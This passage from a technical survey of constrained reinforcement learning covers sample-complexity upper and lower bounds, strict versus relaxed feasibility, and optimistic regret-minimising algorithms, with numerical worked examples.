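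The algorithm solves a discounted problem with $\gamma$ very close to 1 and carries the answer over. For relaxed feasibility it sets $1-\gamma=\varepsilon/(16(B+W))$, which keeps the difference between a policy's discounted average and its long-run average below $\varepsilon/16$. The perturbed rewards, the grid and the shifted threshold all return, and the samples needed are

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{SA(B+W)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\tilde O\!\left(\frac{SA(B+W)}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\right),$$

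with $\varepsilon$ and $\zeta$ now measured per step. Compared with the discounted rates in fractions of the range, $B+W$ has taken the place of $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $B+W=10$ and $\varepsilon=\zeta=0.1$, a problem with a thousand pairs again gives $10^6$ and $10^8$.

Plugging the new $\gamma$ into the discounted bound would give $SA(B+W)/\varepsilon^3$, which is worse than this result by a factor of $1/\varepsilon$. To avoid the loss, Wei and colleagues assume that the sampling noise accumulated along a trajectory is at most of order $\sqrt{B+W}/(1-\gamma)$ for every deterministic policy, instead of the general $1/(1-\gamma)^{3/2}$. The assumption is plausible when all states have similar values, because it then matters little which next state the simulator returns. But it is a condition of the theorem, and the user must also supply $B$, $W$ and, for strict feasibility, a lower bound on $\zeta$.

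Mixtures matter more in this setting because a single policy with fixed action probabilities can't always match one. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) gives a simple example. An agent can stay where it is or leave, and leaving takes it to a goal or a forbidden state with equal probability. It wants to reach the goal but must avoid the forbidden state with probability at least 0.9, so its best option is to leave with total probability 0.2. An agent that leaves with a fixed positive probability at every step is certain to leave eventually, and one that never leaves can't reach the goal. The agent can solve the problem by choosing at random at the start, with an 80% chance of always staying and a 20% chance of leaving.

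### Returning to a place for ever

Wagner and colleagues apply the average-reward algorithm to a different kind of goal. The agent maximises the probability of visiting one set of states infinitely often, subject to a lower limit on the probability of visiting a second set infinitely often. For example, it might have to keep servicing a set of locations while guaranteeing with some probability that it will keep returning to a charging station.

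Their method looks for regions in which the agent can remain forever and travel from any state to any other. Inside such a region, choosing at random among the actions that don't lead out visits every state infinitely often, so the only decision left is whether to stay or move on. The method collapses each region into a single state with a "stay" action, and the task becomes reaching the right region. The probability of reaching a region and remaining there equals the long-run average of a reward of 1 per step inside it, so the algorithm of Wei and colleagues applies. For these rewards the transient time also bounds the bias span, and $W$ drops out of the bound.

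The learner needs

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac1p+\frac{B}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

samples for each state-action pair, where $p$ is the smallest non-zero probability of any transition inside a region. The $1/p$ term is new, and Wagner and colleagues show that it is unavoidable. In one of their examples, the best achievable probability is one half if a certain transition never happens and 1 if it happens at all, however rarely. A learner has to see the transition at least once to tell the two apart, and accepting a larger error in the final probability hardly helps. With $p=10^{-4}$, $B=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, finding the regions takes about 10,000 samples per pair and the optimisation about 1,000.

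The guarantee covers only relaxed feasibility, and Wagner and colleagues leave the exact version to future work. Their theorem doesn't list the variance assumption of Wei and colleagues among its conditions, so anyone relying on the rate should check that the collapsed problem satisfies it. The theorem also assumes that the learner knows bounds on $B$ and $p$. If it doesn't, Wagner and colleagues suggest rerunning the algorithm as samples accumulate. After $N$ samples per pair, the algorithm assumes a transient time of $N^{1/4}$ and aims for an error of $N^{-1/4}$. The loss in the objective and the shortfall in the constraint both converge to zero with probability one, but the learner can't tell how large they are at any given time.

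## How many samples every algorithm needs

In the numerical example above, strict feasibility takes 100 or 10,000 times as many samples as relaxed feasibility, depending on the margin $\zeta$. Those figures are for one algorithm, and a better one might need fewer samples. A minimax lower bound limits how much better any algorithm can be. Under such a bound, every algorithm needs at least a certain number of samples on some problem in a given class, though other problems in the class may be much easier.

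Proofs of such bounds usually rely on problems that are almost the same. Suppose one coin lands heads 50% of the time and another 51%. Over $n$ flips, the expected numbers of heads differ by $0.01n$, while chance moves the count by about $\sqrt n/2$. The difference exceeds the chance variation only once $n$ reaches about 2,500, and no analysis of the flips can avoid this. If a learner must give a different answer for each coin, its answer identifies the coin, so it also needs about 2,500 flips.

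### The bound without a constraint

Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the yardstick for ordinary problems, which they credit to earlier work by Azar and colleagues. To find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best with high probability, every algorithm needs

$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

samples on some problem. ($\Omega$ marks a lower bound that leaves out constants, and we also omit logarithms here.)

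The exponent 3 is easiest to see in a problem where the agent tries to stay in a rewarding state. If an action keeps it there with probability $p$ and each step there earns one unit, the action is worth $1/(1-\gamma p)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, an action is worth 50 if the agent leaves the state 1.01% of the time and 51 if it leaves 0.97% of the time. Telling these two actions apart takes around 60,000 samples.

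More generally, let the chance of leaving be of order $1-\gamma$. A difference of $e$ in value then corresponds to a difference of about $(1-\gamma)^2e$ in $p$. The outcome of one sample, stay or leave, has a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is about $1-\gamma$. The learner needs roughly the variance divided by the squared difference,

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\big((1-\gamma)^2e\big)^2}=\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3e^2},$$

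for each of the $SA$ pairs that might be the better one.

An unconstrained problem is a constrained problem whose threshold every policy meets, so the lower bound on samples for unconstrained learning also applies to constrained learning. Therefore, no algorithm can improve on Vaswani and colleagues' rate for the relaxed problem by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

### What a small error in utility costs

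For strict feasibility the yardstick is too low. Suppose a good action has reward 1 and utility $b$, and a fallback has reward 0 and utility $b+\zeta$. The best policy always plays the good action and earns 1. But if the good action's utility is really $b-\Delta$, the agent must play the fallback with some probability $y$ to reach the threshold:

$$(1-y)(b-\Delta)+y(b+\zeta)=b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad y=\frac{\Delta}{\zeta+\Delta}.$$

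With $\zeta=0.1$ and $\Delta=0.01$, $y$ is 1/11. An error of 1% of the utility range costs 9% of the reward.

Suppose a learner doesn't know whether the good action's utility is $b$ or $b-\Delta$. In the first case, it must play the fallback with probability at most $\varepsilon$ to be within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward. In the second, it must play the fallback with probability at least $\Delta/(\zeta+\Delta)$ to be strictly feasible. Once $\Delta$ exceeds about $\varepsilon\zeta$, no policy meets both requirements, so the learner has to tell the cases apart. If the observed utility varies by order 1 between trials, telling them apart takes about $1/(\varepsilon\zeta)^2$ trials. For $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\zeta=0.1$ that is 40,000, while estimating the utility to within $\varepsilon$ takes only about 400.

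Under relaxed feasibility, the learner doesn't need to tell the two cases apart, because always playing the good action is acceptable in both as long as $\Delta\le\varepsilon$. If the returned policy may miss the threshold by a smaller amount $\tau$, the learner only has to detect a $\Delta$ larger than about $\tau+\varepsilon\zeta$. A tolerance of 0.005, a tenth of $\varepsilon$, cuts the 40,000 trials needed for strict feasibility to 10,000.

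Vaswani and colleagues explain their bound with a similar pair of actions. In their version, the action with the reward falls short of the threshold by $\zeta$ and the fallback exceeds it by the same amount, so the optimal policy plays each action half the time. The reward is $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest possible discounted total, and an error of $\Delta$ in the fallback's utility lowers the expected reward by about $\Delta/(4\zeta(1-\gamma))$. Keeping this loss below $\varepsilon$ requires a $\Delta$ of order $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$.

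### The family of hard problems

The formal proof turns the two actions into a full decision problem. From a fixed start, the agent follows a branching tree of deterministic steps to one of $S+1$ gates, where it has two options. One leads to a safe state with no reward and a total utility of $b+\zeta$. The other leads to a rewarding state, where each step earns one unit of reward and some utility until the agent leaves. The total utility from the rewarding state is below $b$ by an amount of order $\zeta$, so the best policy randomises between the options.

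The problems in the family differ only in how long the agent can expect to stay in the rewarding states:

- In the base problem, the state behind gate 0 has a single action, which keeps the agent there with probability $q_1$. Behind the other $S$ gates there are $A$ actions each, all with a slightly lower probability $q_0$.
- Each of the $SA$ variants changes one of those actions, raising its probability to $q_2$, slightly above $q_1$.

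The differences change the value of staying by only an amount of order $\Delta=\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$. A learner without a constraint could ignore this change, since it is far below $\varepsilon$ when $\zeta$ is a small fraction of $1/(1-\gamma)$. With the constraint, an extra $\Delta$ of utility lets the agent raise its probability of choosing the rewarding option by an amount of order $\Delta/\zeta$. That option is worth about $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the attainable reward rises by an amount of order $\Delta/(\zeta(1-\gamma))=\varepsilon$. A learner that overlooks the special action therefore loses too much reward to meet the accuracy target.

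Suppose that, on every problem in the family, an algorithm has probability at least $1-\delta$ of returning a strictly feasible policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. On the base problem, it must then have probability at least $1-\delta$ of returning a policy that relies on gate 0. On any variant, such a policy is more than $\varepsilon$ from the best, so the algorithm must have probability at most $\delta$ of returning one.

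Now run it on the base problem, and suppose that it samples some action behind another gate fewer than

$$t=\frac{c\,\log(1/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^3\Delta^2}$$

times on average, for a suitable constant $c$. The variant that changes this action is identical to the base problem in every other respect. Vaswani and colleagues show that, with so few samples of the action, typical data from the base problem are at least $4\delta$ times as likely in the variant. The algorithm would then return a gate-0 policy in the variant with probability at least $3\delta$, which contradicts the limit of $\delta$.

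Any of the $SA$ actions could be the special one, so the algorithm must sample each of them $t$ times on average. The total is

$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{SA\log(1/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^3\Delta^2}\right)=\Omega\!\left(\frac{SA\log(1/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\right).$$

This holds even if the algorithm decides what to sample as it goes. The theorem requires small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and a $\gamma$ close enough to 1 that the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ exceeds the logarithm of the number of states. With a shorter horizon, discounting along the tree would remove most of the reward before the agent reached a gate.

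This lower bound matches the upper bound for strict feasibility up to logarithmic factors. In the worst case, strict feasibility therefore takes about $1/((1-\gamma)^2\zeta^2)$ times as many samples as relaxed feasibility, and no algorithm can remove that factor.

### Long-run averages

Wei and colleagues prove a similar separation for long-run averages per step. Their bounds, like their algorithm, use the bias span $W$, which limits how much the starting state matters, and the transient time $B$, which limits how long the agent takes to settle.

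The first bound is

$$\tilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{SAW}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\right),$$

and it covers algorithms that choose their samples adaptively. The hard problems behind it have a diameter $D$, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ expected steps if it takes the fastest route, and $W$ is of order $D$. A second family gives the same expression with $B$ in place of $W$, but only for balanced algorithms, which draw equally many samples from every state-action pair. For balanced algorithms the two combine into $SA(B+W)/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, the rate that Wei and colleagues' own algorithm attains under its variance assumption.

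This leaves a gap when $B$ is much larger than $W$. With a thousand pairs, $\varepsilon=\zeta=0.1$, $W=10$ and $B=90$, the leading term is $10^9$ for balanced algorithms and $10^8$ for adaptive ones. An adaptive algorithm might need up to 10 times fewer samples by taking fewer from pairs that turn out not to matter, but the lower bound doesn't show that such an algorithm exists.

### From simulators to episodes

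All these bounds assume a simulator, but they also apply to online learners, which don't have one. A simulator can reproduce an online learner's experience by starting at the initial state and sampling a next state for each action the algorithm picks until the episode ends. This uses one sample per step, so an online algorithm that needed fewer samples than the bound allows would contradict the bound when run on the simulator. The same argument doesn't extend bounds for online learners to algorithms with a simulator, because an online learner can't sample from a state without first reaching it.

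Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, use this argument for episodes of $H$ steps. They state without proof that the discounted bound translates to $\Omega(SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2))$, and they compare it with the number of episodes their algorithm needs. Replacing $1/(1-\gamma)$ with $H$ gives this expression, but the discounted bound is on the number of samples, and each episode supplies $H$ of them. The substitution therefore yields only $SAH^4/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ episodes.

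The missing factor of $H$ can instead come from transition probabilities that change from step to step. Liu, Li and Yang allow this, so their setting has $H$ tables of probabilities, while the hard family of Vaswani and colleagues has one table for all steps. A family with the special action hidden at one particular step would have $SAH$ candidates instead of $SA$.

Unconstrained problems follow this pattern. Chi and colleagues report a lower bound of $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ on regret when transitions depend on the step. At that rate, bringing the average loss per episode down to $\varepsilon$ takes $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, or $SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$ samples, which is $H$ times what one gets by substituting $H$ into the discounted yardstick. Now add a fallback at the start of each episode. An error of $\Delta$ in utility costs about $H\Delta/\zeta$ in reward, so the learner has to resolve differences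 of about $\varepsilon\zeta/H$. Putting this in place of $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\frac{SAH^3}{(\varepsilon\zeta/H)^2}=\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

episodes, as Liu, Li and Yang state.

The stated rate is therefore probably right, but this calculation is only a sketch. A proof would have to construct the step-dependent family and repeat the likelihood argument for it. With $S=100$, $A=10$, $H=10$ and $\varepsilon=\zeta=1$, the stated bound is $10^8$ episodes and the direct substitution gives $10^7$. If only the smaller bound held, the online algorithm would be within a factor of $H$ of the best possible strict rate instead of matching it.

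### Easier problems, several constraints and harm during learning

A worst-case bound can far exceed the number of samples a particular task needs. In the two-action example, suppose the good action's utility is $b+0.05$. The learner can establish that the action is safe in roughly 400 trials and then return it with no loss of reward, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Jiang and Ye (2024) claim a rate of $\tilde O(1/\varepsilon)$ for constrained problems in the title of their paper. Given the bounds above, such a rate can hold only with constants that depend on the problem, but where those constants are favourable, the learner would need far fewer samples.

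The hard families also have only one constraint. The lower bounds still apply when there are more, since every policy might satisfy the extra ones, but several constraints together could make learning harder. Suppose one action has utilities 1 and 0 under two constraints, another has 0 and 1, and both thresholds are 0.45. With either constraint alone, the largest possible margin is 0.55. With both, the best policy plays each action half the time and has a margin of 0.05. If the $1/\zeta^2$ rate carried over with this joint margin, the learner would need 121 times as many samples as for one constraint alone. Extra constraints are less of a problem under relaxed feasibility, where the upper bound of Vaswani and colleagues, like the earlier one, grows only logarithmically with the number of constraints. Liu, Li and Yang leave the case of several constraints to future work.

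Finally, the definition of success constrains only the policy that the algorithm returns, not its behavior during learning. If the good action's utility is $b-0.005$, each trial falls 0.005 short of the threshold, for a total shortfall of 200 over 40,000 trials. This is harmless in a simulator but can matter on a real machine. A learner that knew the fallback and these figures could run the same trials with no expected shortfall by using the fallback about 5% of the time, which would add only about 2,000 episodes. The sample bound is the same with or without the fallback.

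## Regret bounds for learning online with summed violation

Without a simulator, a learner may need many episodes to reach a remote state. Suppose an episode has ten steps with two actions each, and only one sequence of actions leads to a valuable state. An agent that acts at random reaches that state about once in 1,000 episodes, or about once in a million if the episode has twenty steps. Every failed attempt adds to regret and may also fall short of the utility threshold.

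The usual remedy is optimism, which means that the agent plans with the most favourable model that fits its data. Untried actions then look attractive, so the agent plans to reach them. If an action turns out worse than estimated, the new data lower its estimate and the agent tries something else. In the ten-step example, suppose that nothing is random and that a wrong action leaves the agent in a dead-end state for the rest of the episode. With two states, two actions and ten steps, there are at most 40 combinations of state, action and step to try. An optimistic agent tries at least one new combination per episode until its plan is optimal, so it needs at most 40 episodes.

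### Optimism about reward and utility

Optimism about reward alone isn't enough under a constraint. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (Singh, Gupta and Shroff, 2020) gives an example with two states. Each step in the second state earns one unit of reward and uses one unit of a limited resource, while steps in the first state do neither. From the first state, one action leads to the second with an unknown probability $\theta$ above one half. All other moves have probability one half.

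If $\theta=0.75$, an agent that always takes this action spends 60% of its time in the second state. Suppose utility is one minus the resource used and must average at least 0.45, so the agent may spend at most 55% of its time in that state. A standard optimistic algorithm estimates $\theta$ with increasing precision but still always takes the action, so it misses the threshold by 0.05 per step indefinitely. The best feasible policy takes the action four times in nine.

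Planning with the constraint applied to estimated utilities can wrongly exclude the best feasible policy $\pi^*$, which often has a utility of exactly $b$. If its utility is estimated at $b-0.01$, the planner rules $\pi^*$ out, and the agent may never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

Efroni and colleagues therefore require that the planner always be free to choose $\pi^*$ and that no policy look worse than it really is. An agent can meet both requirements by adding the margins of error to its estimates of reward and utility, and by planning with the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data.

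With high probability, the planned reward is then at least the reward of $\pi^*$, so the regret in an episode is at most the gap between the plan's estimated and true reward. The planned utility also meets the threshold, so the shortfall in utility is at most the gap between the plan's estimated and true utility. Both gaps shrink as the agent revisits the same states. This argument applies to each episode separately, so it bounds even the positive-part versions of regret and violation.

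### Four algorithms with different amounts of computation

Efroni and colleagues analyse four optimistic algorithms. All four estimate rewards, utilities and transition probabilities from the episodes so far, but they differ in how they plan.

Before each episode, OptCMDP solves a linear programme over a set of models, the same kind of programme that HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues use with a simulator. The programme has $S^2AH$ unknowns, or 20,000 for $S=20$, $A=5$ and $H=10$. The agent then runs the resulting policy once and updates its estimates.

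OptCMDP-bonus uses only the estimated transition probabilities and accounts for all the uncertainty with a bonus added to the reward and utility of each state-action pair. The bonus is larger for pairs with fewer visits. The programme then has only $SAH=1{,}000$ unknowns.

For both algorithms, the stated bound on positive-part regret and on positive-part violation grows as

$$\tilde O\big(\sqrt{S\,\mathcal N H^4K}\big),$$

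where $\mathcal N$ is the largest number of next states that can follow any state and action. A factor of $A$ seems to be missing under the root. In a problem with one state and one step, the expression reduces to $\sqrt K$ however many actions there are. But finding the best of $A$ actions with noisy rewards costs about $\sqrt{AK}$ in the worst case, whatever the algorithm. With $A$ restored and all $S$ next states possible, the bound becomes $\sqrt{S^2AH^4K}$, which Liu, Li and Yang also give as the usual result of this type of analysis. For the sizes above it is about $4{,}500\sqrt K$, so the average loss per episode falls to 1 after 20 million episodes.

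The bonus makes the linear programme smaller, but adding it up over an episode can push an estimated total as high as about $\sqrt S H^2$, which is 447 here, although no real total exceeds 10. A planner that works backwards can cap its estimates at the largest possible value at every step. A linear programme over occupancy measures has no obvious place for such a cap, and Efroni and colleagues leave the problem open. Without the cap, the bound has an additional term that doesn't grow with $K$ but is about $4\times10^9$ for these sizes, compared with about $10^5$ for OptCMDP. The main term exceeds it only after roughly $10^{12}$ episodes.

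The other two algorithms use a multiplier. OptDual-CMDP solves one priced problem per episode by backward induction, with optimistic estimates, and then adjusts $\lambda$ using the plan's own estimate of utility. OptPrimalDual-CMDP doesn't even solve the priced problem. It estimates how much reward and utility the current policy would collect after each action, combines them into $Q=Q_r+\lambda Q_u$, and updates

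$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_k(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta Q(s,a)},$$

so actions with a higher priced value gradually become more likely. Because it evaluates a policy by working backwards, it can cap the estimates, which avoids the problem with the bonus.

| | Computation per episode ($S=20$, $A=5$, $H=10$) | What the theorem bounds |
|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Linear programme with 20,000 unknowns | Positive parts |
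| OptCMDP-bonus | Linear programme with 1,000 unknowns | Positive parts |
| OptDual-CMDP | One backward induction | Sums with offsetting |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | One evaluation of the current policy | Sums with offsetting |

OptDual-CMDP and OptPrimalDual-CMDP, which need less computation, also require a policy that strictly exceeds the threshold, while the linear programmes require only a feasible one. Let $\bar\lambda$ be the reward that such a policy loses relative to $\pi^*$, divided by its margin. With $M$ constraints, the regret bound for OptDual-CMDP has the same main term as before plus $\bar\lambda H\sqrt{MK}$, and OptPrimalDual-CMDP adds $(1+M\bar\lambda)H^2\sqrt K$ instead. For one constraint and $\bar\lambda=5$, these additional terms are $50\sqrt K$ and $600\sqrt K$, which are small compared with the main term of $4{,}500\sqrt K$. If few policies are safe and $\bar\lambda$ is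 1,000, they are about $10{,}000\sqrt K$ and $100{,}000\sqrt K$, both larger than the main term.

The main term in the violation bound is $(1+1/\bar\lambda)\sqrt M$ times as large as the main term in the regret bound. With a hundred constraints, the factor $\sqrt M$ is ten, whereas in the bounds for the linear programmes the number of constraints appears only inside a logarithm. The $1/\bar\lambda$ arises because the algorithm uses $\bar\lambda$ to set its step size. It makes the bound larger when $\bar\lambda$ is small, even though a small $\bar\lambda$ means that satisfying the constraints reduces reward only slightly, so the problem should be easy. For the primal-dual version, Efroni and colleagues note that a larger cap on the multiplier would also work.

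They believe the restriction to summed violation reflects how dual methods behave rather than a weakness in their proof. The oscillation in the one-step example supports this. The risky action misses the threshold by 0.6 in 40% of episodes, so positive-part violation grows by 0.24 per episode on average, while the summed violation stays near zero.

### One long run without resets

Unlike an episodic problem, the long-run average setting has no resets, so a bad decision can leave the agent in a bad state for a long time. Singh and colleagues study this setting with an algorithm called UCRL-CMDP, which divides a run of $T$ steps into blocks of equal length and chooses one policy per block. Like OptCMDP, it selects a model and a policy together, so that the policy meets the constraint in the selected model. If no plausible model allows that, it follows a default policy for the block.

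The analysis assumes that under any fixed policy, the agent eventually settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting, whatever state it starts in. Under this assumption, expected regret and expected summed violation are both at most $\tilde O(T^{2/3})$. Both totals count what the agent actually collects.

The exponent comes from the choice of block length. With blocks of $T^\alpha$ steps, the agent changes policy about $T^{1-\alpha}$ times, and each change adds a roughly constant amount to the regret while the process settles into its new pattern. But the agent can't react to new data within a block. The proof allows the number of visits to each pair to differ from its expected value by as much as a whole block, and these deviations add up to about $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$ over all blocks. The two terms are equal at $\alpha=1/3$, where both are $T^{2/3}$. For a million steps, this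 means 10,000 blocks of 100 steps and a leading term of 10,000, where a $\sqrt T$ rate would give 1,000. Singh and colleagues also state a lower bound of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, for a weighted sum of the regrets, which doesn't rule out a better rate than theirs.

Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal (2021), in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations*, reach the $\sqrt T$ rate. Their algorithm changes policy only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. The number of changes then grows with the logarithm of $T$, so settling costs little. It also plans with a threshold that is stricter than the real one by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\log t/t}$ at time $t$. The strictness fades as the estimates improve, and the surpluses repay early shortfalls, so the summed violation over the whole run stays below a constant however large $T$ is.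 (The method covers more general goals too, such as a concave function of the average reward.)

This result needs a large margin or a very long run. For an ordinary linear constraint, the theorem requires

$$\zeta> S\,T_M\sqrt{\frac{A\log T}{T}},$$

where $\zeta$ is the margin per step and $T_M$ is the longest expected time to get from one state to another under any policy. With $S=20$, $A=5$, $T_M=50$ and $\zeta=0.1$, the condition holds only after about 12 billion steps. An agent that doesn't know in advance how long it will run needs a margin larger than $ST_M\sqrt A$, which is impossible when utility lies between 0 and 1.

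### Where the extra factor of S came from

Over $K$ episodes, the bound of $\sqrt{S^2AH^4K}$ exceeds the unconstrained lower bound of $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ by a factor of $\sqrt{SH}$. This corresponds to a factor of $SH$ in the number of episodes needed for a given accuracy, which is 200 in the example. Liu, Li and Yang removed this gap for problems with one constraint.

The factor of $S$ comes from one step in the older proofs. After $n$ visits to a state-action pair, the planner's error there is

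$$\sum_{s'}\big(\hat p(s')-p(s')\big)\,\hat V(s'),$$

where $\hat V(s')$ is the estimated total from $s'$ onwards. If $\hat V$ didn't depend on the samples behind $\hat p$, errors for different next states would largely cancel, leaving at most about $H/(2\sqrt n)$. But, as with a simulator, the planner chooses its policy using the same samples. The older proofs guard against the worst case by adding up the absolute errors $|\hat p(s')-p(s')|$ and multiplying by $H$. With 20 equally likely next states, 1,000 visits and $H=10$, this gives about 1.1, where a fixed $\hat V$ would give at most 0.16. The ratio grows as $\sqrt S$, so the number of episodes grows by a factor of $S$.

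Liu, Li and Yang explain why two existing ways around this for unconstrained problems don't carry over directly. In one, Azar and colleagues replace $\hat V$ with the true optimal values, which don't depend on the samples, and show that the remaining difference is small. Their argument requires the optimal policy to be the best choice from every state at every step, which may not hold under constraints because Bellman's principle can fail.

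Zhang and colleagues instead rely on the order of the calculation. A backward planner computes the values for step $h+1$ from data about later steps only, so once the number of visits to each pair is fixed, those values are independent of the samples for step $h$, and errors can cancel again. A constraint breaks this independence because the planner has to compare the expected utility of the whole episode with $b$, which makes its choice at a late step depend on the estimates for all the earlier ones.

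Adding utility to the reward with a multiplier $\lambda$ restores the independence, because the planner can work backwards for any fixed $\lambda$. The multiplier still depends on all the data, so the algorithm rounds it to a grid, as Vaswani and colleagues do in the simulator setting, and the proof covers every value on the grid.

### Batches, bonuses and the inner loop

The algorithm of Liu, Li and Yang treats rewards and utilities as known and learns only the transition probabilities. It repeats the following steps for $K$ episodes.

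1. Starting from $\lambda=0$, run $R$ rounds of the same primal-dual loop that Vaswani and colleagues use, inside the estimated model. Each round requires one backward induction.
2. Pick one of the $R$ policies at random and follow it for an episode.
3. If the number of visits to some state-action pair at some step has doubled since its last update, re-estimate the transition probabilities there. Use only the samples collected since that update, then start a new batch.

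Discarding older batches loses only a constant factor, because the latest batch contains about half of all the visits. In return, the model changes rarely, since the visit count of each of the $SAH$ combinations can double at most $\log_2K$ times. For 1,000 combinations and $10^5$ episodes, this allows at most about 17,000 updates. The proof has to cover every possible schedule of updates. With doubling, the logarithm of the number of schedules is $SAH$ up to logarithmic factors. If the model changed after every episode, that logarithm would grow in proportion to $K$, and the bound would be useless.

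The planner adds a bonus to both reward and utility. For a pair with $N$ samples in its batch, the bonus is

$$c_1\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\hat p}(\hat V_{h+1})\,\ell}{N}}+c_2\,\frac{H\ell}{N},$$

where $\ell$ is a logarithm that depends on the confidence level. The variance measures how much the estimated future total depends on which next state the agent reaches. If all the next states are equally good, errors in their probabilities hardly matter and the first term vanishes. A bonus based on the largest possible total would be as big there as anywhere else.

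These bonuses determine the size of the main error. Summing the first term over all steps and episodes and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum_{k,h}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}}{N}}\ \le\ \sqrt{\sum_{k,h}\frac1N}\;\sqrt{\sum_{k,h}\mathrm{Var}} .$$

Each batch contributes at most a constant to the sum of $1/N$, because the agent makes about $N$ further visits before it replaces an estimate based on $N$ samples. The first sum is therefore about $SAH$, up to a logarithm. As in the simulator analysis, the variances along an episode add up to at most order $H^2$, so the second sum is about $H^2K$. The square root of their product is $\sqrt{SAH\cdot H^2K}=\sqrt{SAH^3K}$.

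The algorithm shifts the threshold in the same directions as the simulator algorithm. It plans with $b'=b-\tau$ for relaxed feasibility and with $b'=b+\Delta$ for strict feasibility. In the strict case, the shift must also offset the upward bias that the bonus gives to estimated utility.

### Splitting the regret into four parts

Let $\pi'$ be the best policy in the real environment for the shifted threshold $b'$, and let $\hat V$ stand for estimates that include the bonus. The regret in episode $k$ is then

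$$\big(V_r^{\pi^*}-V_r^{\pi'}\big)+\big(V_r^{\pi'}-\hat V_r^{\pi'}\big)+\big(\hat V_r^{\pi'}-\hat V_r^{\pi_k}\big)+\big(\hat V_r^{\pi_k}-V_r^{\pi_k}\big).$$

The first difference is the reward lost by shifting the threshold. It is never positive when $b'$ is below $b$. When $b'=b+\Delta$, consider a mixture that follows the safest policy with probability $\Delta/\zeta$ and $\pi^*$ otherwise. Its expected utility is at least $b+\Delta$, and it loses at most $H\Delta/\zeta$ in reward. Since $\pi'$ earns at least as much reward as this mixture, it also loses at most $H\Delta/\zeta$.

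The second difference is at most zero with high probability because of optimism. The policy $\pi'$ depends on the environment and the chosen shift but not on the data, so the bonus is large enough to cover the errors in its estimate.

The third difference arises because the inner loop stops after $R$ rounds. If the grid runs from 0 to $U$ in steps of $\varepsilon_1$, the difference is at most $UH/\sqrt R+2\varepsilon_1H\sqrt R$. It can be made as small as desired with more rounds and a finer grid, which takes more computation but no more data.

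The last difference is how much the model overestimates the reward of the policy the agent follows. Summed over all episodes, it is the $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ derived above. Apart from the choice of a small $\Delta$, this is the only part of the regret that needs more episodes to shrink.

Summed violation breaks down similarly. Over $K$ episodes, it is at most the model's error in utility, which is again $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, plus the loop's shortfall against $b'$, plus $K(b-b')$. The last term is $K\tau$ in the relaxed case and $-K\Delta$ in the strict case, where it offsets the other two.

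### From regret to episodes

After $K$ episodes, the algorithm returns the mixture of all $K$ policies, whose loss in reward is the regret divided by $K$. For relaxed feasibility, Liu, Li and Yang set $\tau=\varepsilon/2$ and run the loop long enough for its error to be negligible. That leaves a loss of about $\sqrt{SAH^3/K}$ in reward and about the same in utility, plus $\varepsilon/2$. Both are below $\varepsilon$ after

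$$K=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

episodes. For strict feasibility they set $\Delta=\zeta\varepsilon/(2H)$, so that tightening the threshold costs at most $\varepsilon/2$ in reward. The model's average error in utility must now fall below $\Delta$ instead of $\varepsilon$, which takes

$$K=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{SAH^3}{\Delta^2}\right)=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\right)$$

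episodes. With $S=20$, $A=5$, $H=10$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\zeta=2$, the leading terms are $10^5$ episodes for relaxed feasibility and 2.5 million for strict. The ratio of 25 is $H^2/\zeta^2$.

The relaxed rate matches the lower bound for unconstrained problems, and the strict rate matches the translated simulator bound, if that translation is right. So having to travel to states to explore them doesn't worsen the rate. A state that is hard to reach contributes little to any policy's expected total, so the agent can tolerate a poor estimate of it. A simulator-based method that samples every state-action pair equally takes as many samples from these states as from common ones.

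The rates omit large constants. In the bonus, $c_1$ is about 51 and $c_2$ about 60, and $\ell$ is about 40 for these sizes at 95% confidence. The second term of the bonus exceeds 10, the largest possible total, until a batch contains about 2,400 samples. But $10^5$ episodes give each of the 1,000 combinations only 1,000 visits on average, so with the published constants most estimates would still be at their cap and the agent would have learned very little. A practitioner would probably use much smaller bonuses and give up the formal guarantee. Liu, Li and Yang report no experiments that show how small the bonuses could be.

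### What the user must supply and accept

Like its simulator counterpart, the strict version needs $\zeta$ as an input to set the shift $\Delta$. A cautious user can underestimate $\zeta$, but entering 0.5 when the true value is 2 makes $\Delta$ four times smaller and multiplies the number of episodes by 16, from 2.5 million to 40 million. Entering 8 instead makes $\Delta$ four times too large, and the shift alone may reduce the reward by up to 2 units, twice the permitted error. The theorem also covers only one constraint.

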